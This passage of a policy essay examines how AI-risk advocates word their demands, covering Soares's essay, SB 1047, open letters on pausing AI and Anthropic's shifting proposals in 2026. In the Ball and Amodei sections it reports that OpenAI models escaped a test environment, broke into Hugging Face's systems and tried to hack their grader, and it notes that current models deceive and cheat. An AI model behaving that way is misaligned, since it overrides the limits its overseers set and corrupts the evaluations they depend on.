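Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence. In 2025 he published MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urges people who fear AI, including those who work in policy, to say what they believe. He argues that listeners pick up on shame, so they will treat an adviser's fear as embarrassing if she does, but are more likely to take the danger seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious threat.

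Soares's best-known evidence is a dinner in Washington with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe out humanity, and thought the process could start in as little as three years.

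One critic replied that this was evidence about which beliefs are well received, not about how to express them. That seems right, because the official already held the alarming view, so the dinner didn't show that blunt speech persuades anyone. It did show that the guests had misjudged their listener and would have gone on misjudging him if he had been as guarded as they were. Soares can't share all the details of such dinners, and people sometimes tell him that politicians may just be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

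He also describes the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Soares acknowledges that the rest of his evidence is selective. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had endorsed it publicly when he wrote. These members may have been protecting their reputations, much like Morris's adviser.

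#### The dispute over SB 1047

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. By Soares's summary, the bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought it might have become law if it had been slightly weaker. Soares had advised the drafters to be explicit about extinction and to propose rules with teeth. He thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt by established companies to shut out competitors. He considered this a natural mistake, because people who really believed that everyone was going to die would not be expected to ask for annual reports.

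This is close to the second example from Che and colleagues, in which asking for the milder policy makes the problem look small. But a bolder bill would not have removed the other objections. Soares quotes Senator Ted Cruz warning that regulation would set America behind China, and a halt would face the same objection. When an interviewer asked Vice President J.D. Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

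A critic of the essay argued that a stricter SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares replied that he recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass, though he allowed that this might be hindsight. He had expected it to do more good if it passed, and to improve the public conversation either way. The two were therefore closer on the bill's chances than their argument suggests, and disagreed mainly about how much a weak law is worth and whether proposing one teaches people that the danger is minor.

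They also disagreed about timing. The critic thought politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as summer 2023, and that blunt advocates deserved some of the credit for the change since then. Another reader, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance even to the words "extinction" and "AGI", and thought bluntness had been counterproductive then but no longer was. Soares's friend similarly conceded only that courage had worked in 2025. By September 2026, industry leaders were themselves calling for a slowdown, so an adviser who did the same took much less risk.

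#### Confidence and certainty

Several readers worried that Soares's advice suits people who are nearly certain of disaster. One who put the risk closer to 25% said he could not honestly announce that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because many ways of stopping it would make things worse. He compared making such an announcement to the position of Iranian leftists who were sure the Shah's regime had to end but did not foresee what would replace it.

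Another reader agreed with Soares about shame but not about the message. He suggested that people find a claim they can defend without embarrassment, even one as modest as saying that the threat is real and society should do more about it. This version of the advice is easier to accept because an expert can follow it by stating her own view plainly, whatever it is. Like the demands for honesty from Leahy and his co-author, it doesn't require her to campaign for a halt.

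### Small wins and party labels

In 2024, Trevor Levin argued for modest requests. He thought people in AI safety relied too heavily on the idea of the Overton window, which makes it easy to forget that a radical proposal can narrow the range of acceptable ideas as well as widen it. Busy policymakers judge proposals quickly, by who supports them and how credible those people seem, so a demand that sounds unreasonable can damage its author's allies and their other ideas. In his experience, the more effective groups in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and that make the next request smaller. His example was the farm lobby, which quietly makes friends with everybody and collects tens of billions of dollars in subsidies each year.

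Levin's example from AI was the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order. They gave a government office the legal authority to collect information about advanced models, which later governments could expand rather than create. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This weakens the assumption that small wins accumulate, but it doesn't refute Levin's argument, because a law is harder to undo than an executive order.

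People with experience of Washington disagreed with Levin. One pointed out that Congress now passes few bills, mostly sweeping reforms or huge packages, which favours large requests. However, small measures can also pass as part of those packages. Another person had informally asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings. They complained about visitors who were uninformed or had no concrete request, and none mentioned ideas that were too radical. But policymakers who find a group too radical may simply stop meeting it. Levin replied that the more radical the proposal, the better its advocate has to explain it.

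He granted that the small-win strategy needs time. If there were no time to build on early successes, he wrote, it would be better to take a 2% chance at a policy that would work, but with five years left he still preferred small wins. This is the trade-off in Morris's model between the present decision and later ones, and it accounts for much of the disagreement between Levin and Soares. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years will value a reputation for moderation less than someone who expects to be lobbying the same committee in 2040.

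Leicht worries that strong demands could lead politicians to associate AI safety with one party. Members of the other party would then have a reason to oppose even reporting rules they find sensible. The association could last for years after everyone had forgotten the demand that caused it, and it would extend to people who never made that demand.

Leicht fears that bold demands could make AI a partisan issue, and the experiments offer only indirect evidence on this. Conservatives found Dr Wilson less credible than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything, which suggests that moderation may do little to remove a partisan label once an issue has one. In Simpson and colleagues' study, radical tactics had much the same effect on Republicans, Democrats and independents. But climate change already divided the American parties when both studies took place, so neither could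 show whether bold demands make an issue partisan in the first place.

Levin said he knew of little systematic evidence on either side and asked for more. A campaign group could gather some by randomising what it asks for in its meetings with legislators' offices. Half the offices would hear a request for a halt followed by a request for reporting rules, and the other half would hear only the second request. Comparing support for the rules in the two halves would give a rough measure of how asking for a halt affects the rules' chances. Detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found would take about 1,600 offices, three times the number in Congress. But the adviser in the earlier calculation only needed to know whether asking for a halt would halve support for the rules. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% would take about 160 offices, which a group like ControlAI could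 manage.

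## How open letters on pausing AI were worded and who signed them

Between March 2023 and July 2026, campaigners asked AI experts to sign four prominent open letters, whose requests ranged from mild to bold. Several experts signed one letter after declining to sign or opposing another. A signature is weaker evidence than an essay of what someone thinks best, because signers usually endorse wording they did not write. Many signers also explained why they signed, which makes their signatures more informative.

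### What the letters requested

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter in March 2023, calling on AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

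| Letter | Request | Details given | Prominent signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause the training of more powerful models | Applies above GPT-4's level, for at least six months | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | None | Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Two conditions for lifting the prohibition | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Wozniak, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
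| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Develop the means to pace automated AI research | Addressed to the US government; effort to be international | Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao, Anca Dragan |

The pause letter was the most specific, and anyone could have checked six months later whether developers had complied. The 2025 prohibition would last longer, until most scientists agreed that superintelligence would be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. But it would cover only AI that could greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, as calling the prohibition "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

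How strict the 2025 statement is depends on when one expects superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the statement's loudest critics thought superintelligence was more than a few years away. If they are right, the prohibition would hardly affect companies for years. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2028 would see the prohibition as a much bigger demand than a six-month pause.

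The signers of the 2026 letter wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The numbers of signatures are hard to compare. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 for the Statement on Superintelligence, while the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which was for company employees, had 1,134 at launch. According to akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list that day, 533 of the signers (47%) worked at Anthropic and 267 (24%) were anonymous. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees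 signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter.

### Explanations of the wording

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that the center's 2023 statement was short because longer ones can obscure the main message and "people might object to small details". The statement proposed no policies, but he hoped it would prompt more thought about which ones could reduce the risks.

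His worry about small details concerned potential signers rather than governments. Organisers can weaken a request because they think legislators would reject a stronger one, which is trimming as defined earlier, or because they think other experts wouldn't sign it. The resulting text may be the same, but the second reason would apply even if governments were ready to adopt whatever the experts proposed.

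The preamble to the 2025 statement gives its purpose as creating "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts and public figures opposed a rush to superintelligence. Agreement becomes common knowledge when each person also knows that the others agree, and knows that the others know it. This remedies pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately think.

The policy analyst Dean Ball criticised the statement for not describing how a prohibition would work. He thought any concrete version would be much less pleasant to sign, and he feared that enforcing a ban would require a global body with too much power. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

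The conditions for lifting the prohibition may have strengthened Ball's opposition. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had only said never to build superintelligence, because he was concerned about how research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Kokotajlo, who signed, had imagined that the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to attract people like Ball. "I guess they were wrong," he wrote. Kokotajlo was guessing at their intentions, and Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent. Still, the episode suggests that softening a proposal can backfire if no one asks the people it is meant to win over.

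The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, that helped organise the 2026 letter. Outsiders disagree about the reason for one phrase in the letter, which describes the new effort as building on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models. Soares thought the companies were trying to look as if they had matters under control. Mowshowitz thought the phrase was meant to persuade the White House by linking the request to something the government was already doing. Neither had evidence beyond the text and its setting.

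Soares and Mowshowitz both thought the letter understated the danger. Soares called it "softpedaling" and wanted it to say that society might need the option to stop. Mowshowitz preferred that version but supported the milder wording because he thought many people would not have signed a letter with the word "stop" in it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, suggested that the cautious language might instead reflect the political climate. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few clear rules. If Mowshowitz is right, the organisers compromised to win over other employees. They would have been trimming their request to what seemed politically feasible only if Nolan is right and they compromised to win over the government.

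### Signing without expecting a pause

Many people who signed the March 2023 letter did not think it would achieve the six-month pause it called for. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, including interviews with 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause, and none of the signatories they spoke to was strongly confident that one was realistic.

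The signers' reasons varied. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act and said "a thousand signatures won't make a difference". Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Joe Kwon, who works on making AI models behave reliably in new situations, would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, who feared that AI could wipe out humanity, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

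These reasons can be added to the earlier formula for the value of a request. If a bold request brings benefits S even when nobody adopts it, its value is

V = p × B + S

In the earlier example, asking for a halt was worth 2 units and asking for reporting rules was worth 4. If the publicity around a letter calling for a halt adds more than 2 units, signing it becomes the better choice, even though the halt's chance of adoption is still 2%. A person can therefore reasonably sign a letter calling for a pause even if they expect no pause to happen.

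S can also be negative. Mowshowitz declined to sign the pause letter, which he thought deeply flawed, but was glad at first that it existed. He later called this a mistake. He thought the letter weakened the extinction statement two months later and let critics mock anyone worried about AI by claiming that they must have wanted that pause. Reiner guessed that the letter had slowed companies down, though he admitted that nobody could know. S may be even harder to estimate than the chance of a pause.

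Some signatories did not want the pause that the letter requested. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but saw its potential for public impact. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, neither expected nor hoped for a pause and did not want OpenAI to stop its work. He signed because he thought nothing else would get as much attention from the media and regulators.

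Kwon and Perilli signed the same text, but only Perilli publicly supported a stronger measure than he wanted. Kwon had at least some sympathy for the moratorium and thought the attempt worthwhile even if it failed. Perilli did the opposite of trimming, which can also mislead readers, since a legislator who saw his name on the list would probably conclude that he wanted a pause.

The interviews are good evidence that such signatories existed but weak evidence of how common they were. Only about a quarter of those contacted contributed, and people with doubts may have been more eager to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May 2023, when a month or more had passed without a pause, so some people may have remembered their expectations as lower than they were. Struckman and Kupiec let all interviewees check how the paper represented them, which makes outright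 misunderstandings less likely.

### Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and 2025

Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had the same low expectations of a pause as these signatories, but he treated them as an objection to it. He left Google in spring 2023, partly so he could discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about how this would affect the company. He still worked there when the pause letter appeared, and Meyer reports that he was holding back from criticising any company at the time. His job may therefore explain why he did not sign the letter, but it does not explain the objection he raised after leaving.

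In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He also said that he was in the camp that considered AI an existential risk, and that the risk was close enough that people should be working very hard on it. He told CNN that if the United States stopped, China wouldn't. At a conference that month, he said that stopping development might be rational but that expecting it was naive, because companies and countries were competing with each other (Sara Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

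On 5 May 2023 he gave another reason for not calling for a pause, tweeting that AI had so much possible benefit that "we should continue to develop it" while putting comparable resources into making it safe. This reason concerns what would be best rather than what is feasible, so it would apply even if every government were ready to stop. His conference remark suggests that he might have supported a halt if its adoption were assured, but his tweet suggests that he would not have.

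Hinton signed the extinction statement at the end of that month. In October 2025, he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

A change in his view of the risk could have contributed, for example if he had come to think superintelligence was nearer. But he was already warning of an existential threat in 2023, so he had not simply become worried since then. His signature also does not show that he had come to think a prohibition was feasible, since people sign letters without expecting them to succeed.

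The simplest explanation is that the two letters asked for different things. A pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have delayed many of the benefits Hinton mentioned, including those in medicine. A prohibition on superintelligence would let companies keep developing less capable AI. He could have opposed the pause in 2023 and supported the prohibition in 2025 without changing his views.

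Feasibility may still have played a part, because he seems to have thought the narrower goal would be easier to agree on. At the 2023 conference, he said that competition would keep AI development going, but that people should be able to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover because everyone was "in the same boat" with respect to the existential threat.

Asking Hinton whether he would now sign the March 2023 letter would help explain his apparent change. If he would not, the difference between the requests probably explains most of it. If he would, he would also have to say whether he had changed his mind about the politics, the danger or the benefits of continuing.

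### People who refused, waited or changed sides

Others refused to sign the pause letter for very different reasons. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but signed the extinction statement, which did not mention a pause. Meyer suspected that AI executives liked that statement because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do. The suspicion is reasonable, but an executive who feared extinction and disagreed with the earlier letter's remedy would probably have signed too.

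The Wengers, who fund research on AI and climate change, had held back from earlier appeals for a pause but signed the Statement on Superintelligence. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, says they had hoped that AI companies would make more progress on alignment and that society would prepare. It says new evidence about AI convinced them, over the month before they signed, that capabilities had moved far ahead of what anyone was ready for. They did not claim that a pause had become more likely, and they described signing as "a small act without any immediate consequences".

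Ball's case is harder to interpret. After criticising the 2025 statement, he signed the 2026 letter as OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but that failing to plan how to do it would be negligent. This fits well with his earlier complaint that the 2025 statement made a demand without a mechanism, since the 2026 letter asked for one to be developed. But his employer also endorsed the letter, and there was new evidence of danger shortly before it appeared, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

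### What the 2026 signers wanted

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many signers and that "they don't want a pause". By the end of launch day, 70 signers had published comments, which show a wider range of views. Luke Bennett of Anthropic wrote that there was nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might be urgently needed in the near future.

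Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, though he wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if handled badly, but he signed because he preferred a carefully planned attempt to a hasty one in a crisis. People with views like these may think the best policy is to prepare the tools and wait, and they would have no reason to ask for more even if governments were willing to do more.

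Only about 6% of signers wrote comments, so the comments do not establish how many signers held each view. But some commenters wanted more than the letter's modest request. Some of them may have hoped that signing would make a slowdown easier to achieve. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies saw that the others also thought a slowdown was needed.

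David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, came closest to describing trimming. He feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated near-term slowdown, but he doubted that the world could agree on one quickly enough. He still considered broad agreement on the letter a valuable step. Clyde stated his preference next to his signature, much as Karnofsky had in 2023, but he had no say in how strong the letter's request was. He might have signed a call for an immediate slowdown just as readily.

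## How Anthropic's policy recommendations changed from 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published four long essays in 2026 on AI and what to do about it. He wrote them in his own words, whereas people who signed open letters mostly endorsed somebody else's. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but in September he asked the whole industry to slow down. Comparing these two positions avoids one difficulty in comparing Karnofsky with Krueger, because the author and his employer were the same both times. However, AI models, American politics and Anthropic's finances all changed during the year, and any of them could have affected what he asked for.

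| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei recommended or did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic adopts a scaling policy that commits it to pause training if its safety measures fall behind |
| 2024 | It proposes amendments to California's SB 1047, then gives the amended bill cautious support |
| 2025 | It supports transparency laws, including California's SB 53 |
| January 2026 | Amodei calls a substantial slowdown untenable and recommends starting with transparency laws |
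| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its unilateral commitment to pause |
| June 2026 | Amodei asks for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower growth in AI capabilities |
| October 2026 | Politico publishes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices |
| November 2026 | Amodei proposes a broader law, and Anthropic adopts a 14-day waiting period |

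### Two California bills

Amodei gave his fullest account of the politics in a December 2026 post on X, after a critic questioned whether Anthropic would actually support the laws it publicly called for. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, includes a translation of the whole post.

In Amodei's account, Anthropic soon concluded that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral, and that all of the large companies detested it. Anthropic, which had about 500 employees, did not consider itself a large company. Amodei is fairly sure that the original bill never had any chance of becoming law, so he looked for a compromise. He spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks and wrote most of the letter in which Anthropic proposed amendments. The other companies still found the amended bill too strict.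 Anthropic refused to weaken it further because it did not think a weaker bill would be worth supporting.

Majone wanted anyone who calls a policy infeasible to name the constraint, and Amodei does so for SB 1047, which needed the consent of a large company and did not have it. But he also had an objection unrelated to votes. In a footnote to his June 2026 essay, he traces his mixed feelings about the bill to Anthropic's experience with its own scaling policy. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, he writes, rules that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company's own policy. Amodei would still have had this objection if Newsom had promised to sign the original bill, so the amendments were not simply an attempt to trim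 the bill to what was politically feasible.

SB 53, the transparency law that California passed in 2025, is a clearer case. According to the December post, Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger proposal that became one of the inputs to the bill, but the bill's author had to compromise to keep another large company neutral. Anthropic supported the weaker text. It would presumably have supported its own stronger draft if that had been sure to pass. Amodei says the company made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a start, which would make this open trimming of the kind Karnofsky practised.

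Amodei also thinks the small step of SB 53 led to larger ones. He credits it with allowing Anthropic to promote stronger bills in five other states, and says the company played a key part in passing the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois. He argues that safety campaigners, by contrast, unintentionally helped to build a lasting coalition against AI regulation by pushing too strong a bill in SB 1047 and making it partisan on social media. Soares, who had wanted SB 1047 to be bolder, drew the opposite lesson from the bill's defeat. Neither man can point to a similar state where campaigners tried the other approach, and Amodei was writing two years later in defence of his own decisions.

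### January and February 2026

In the January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave two arguments against a slowdown. The first was that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that people would keep discovering it. The second was that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because nobody could enforce an agreement and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. His recommendation for legislation was modest, to start with transparency rules for frontier AI companies (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

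In January, one reader asked why Amodei was so sure that a slowdown would fail when he distrusted other people's confident predictions that AI would escape human control. The reader also asked how much his forecast would change after a "warning shot", an alarming incident short of catastrophe. Such an incident took place within months.

In February, Anthropic removed from its scaling policy the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also pointed out that governments had been slow to act on AI safety. In 2023, Karnofsky had hoped that company policies would at least make pauses part of industry standards, and this change removed an important pause commitment.

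Anthropic argued that pausing its own training would do little good, or some harm, if nobody else joined in. It did not claim that the pause was infeasible, and it could have stopped training its own models without anyone's approval. If it had been certain that its competitors would stop too, its stated reasoning would have favoured keeping the commitment. The decision also freed Anthropic from a promise that could have cost it a great deal of money, and a company that cared only about revenue would have found the same argument just as convenient.

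### The admission in June

In June, Amodei wrote that the measures that had "felt like all that was possible" were "not enough". So Anthropic had been asking for measures he considered inadequate. This was trimming only if he had a better policy in mind and held it back, and his account suggests he did not. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, which would have made it hard to design the right policy "even if there had been the will to act".

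By June, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to cybersecurity. He now wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed.

Amodei also wrote that a "remarkable public backlash" against unregulated AI had helped make policymakers unusually open to action. In the December post, he says that nobody pressed Anthropic to make the June proposal, and that AI progress and the changed political environment together made it possible to go beyond transparency. He thus acknowledged that feasibility played a part in the proposal. It is hard to say how large a part, because the same model both showed that AI was dangerous and alarmed the officials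 who would have to regulate it. Anthropic might have made the same proposal even if Congress had been hostile.

He also decided not to ask for more in June. He wrote that the most powerful AI systems might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that could be turned into weapons, and might then need harsher rules. But he preferred not to get ahead of the evidence, as in 2024. An expert who reasons this way will ask for more whenever the danger becomes clearer, which to an outsider will look much like asking for more whenever Congress becomes friendlier.

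### Why Amodei asked for a slowdown in September

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons he changed his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

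He adds that a slowdown would be more useful now than in 2023, when he says a pause "made little sense" because researchers had nothing worthwhile to do with the extra time. He compares studying the alignment of those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use them to study how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

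In the formula V = p × B, Amodei's reasons all raise B, the benefit of slowing down, but not p, the chance that governments and companies would agree to do so. If these reasons are complete, he would have changed his recommendation in September even if the politics had been the same as in January. His remark about 2023 also means that political feasibility was not why he declined to call for a pause that year. He would not have wanted one even if every government had been ready to order it.

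But in January he had objected to a slowdown because he doubted it was feasible, and he answered that objection by dividing the request into three steps. Anthropic could take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. The second needed coordination between companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments because the law makes some of it difficult. Only the third needed cooperation from authoritarian governments, which he asked for only "to the extent this is possible". He also argued that coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. His views on feasibility seem to have affected how he designed the proposal more than whether he made one.

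Amodei may also have been partly following his employees, who had supplied almost half the signatures on the July letter about pacing, which he signed too. He may have expected a better reception than he would have had in January, but he did not get one from David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, reported that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The question is fair for the first step, which Anthropic took without permission, but not for the second, because companies may need legal cover to agree on limits.

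### The draft bill

While Amodei was publicly calling for a slowdown, Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill that did not include one. Politico published the draft on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would have let the government block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, with losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In his June essay, Amodei had asked for a power to block "unacceptable risks" and included automated research among the dangers. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws.

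Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI bill, which they said would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. He thought it seemed to put Anthropic's business interests ahead of its concern for safety, and feared that it could forestall stronger regulation later.

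In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government. Cimino said the draft did not include everything the company ultimately wanted in law, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether they could be written as policy. Mowshowitz accepted that a bill people circulate is a request, not their ideal solution. But he was troubled that Anthropic was still offering such a weak starting point in September, because this suggested it would be roughly satisfied with a compromise he found unacceptable.

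In the December post, Amodei describes the draft as a quick attempt to put the June proposal into legal language after some congressional offices asked for it. He says it was a mistake to package the text like a complete bill, and that the part overriding state laws was too broad. He had not read the draft. He had read every word of SB 1047, and says he would have done the same here if Anthropic had been seriously pushing to pass the bill.

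If Cimino and Amodei are right, the draft omitted pacing because of timing, and Anthropic would have written the same text that month even if Congress had been certain to pass whatever it wrote. The narrow blocking power is harder to explain by timing. Amodei defends limits on such powers on their merits, arguing that agencies that can block products at will often become lax, while agencies that have to justify their decisions, for example to a court, tend to be more rigorous. He names no agency of either kind. His argument supports making regulators give reasons, but it does not explain why a model that might kill 40 people should fall below the threshold.

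### The proposals of November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

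On overriding state laws, Amodei now wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". The October draft had taken a different position, and no discovery about AI's dangers in those six weeks obviously explains the change. Amodei says the draft was careless, which fits his public opposition in 2025 to an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. But safety advocates had also just attacked the draft, and the midterm elections were about to shift the balance of power in Washington. Either could have persuaded Anthropic that the draft's broader override of state laws would lose it more support than it gained. Even so, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the new proposals' reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

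Amodei still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A verifiable guarantee that every country would stop would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. On his stated views, he would not recommend a pause even with that guarantee, so his decision not to recommend one was not a concession to political feasibility. He did say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

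Anthropic also acted on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. It would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving the capabilities of later ones. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wanted the law to impose on everyone. This matches the reasoning behind the February decision, that Anthropic will accept more restraint if its competitors have to accept it too.

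The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that is indefensible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by only 84 days, even if nobody made any progress while waiting. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September, he had thought that Amodei wanted to slow down from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe choice was to stop. After seeing the new figures, he changed the 50 to 85. He holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

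On the same assumptions, the waits Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. That is close to the lower end of the extra year or two that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström's calculation is therefore a strong criticism of Anthropic's promise to act alone, but a weaker one of Amodei's request to Congress. Häggström also expects catastrophe unless the companies stop, while Amodei thinks careful work can make the risk very small. So even if each were certain of getting the policy he wanted, only Häggström would ask for a halt.

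Mowshowitz is closer to Amodei on the details. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he strongly agrees that states should stay free to go further and that complying with a new law should not protect companies from being sued. He objects to the strategy behind the essay, which is for Anthropic to lead the industry so that competitors copy its safety practices. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", and thinks the company also encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing ahead itself.

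### Commercial interest

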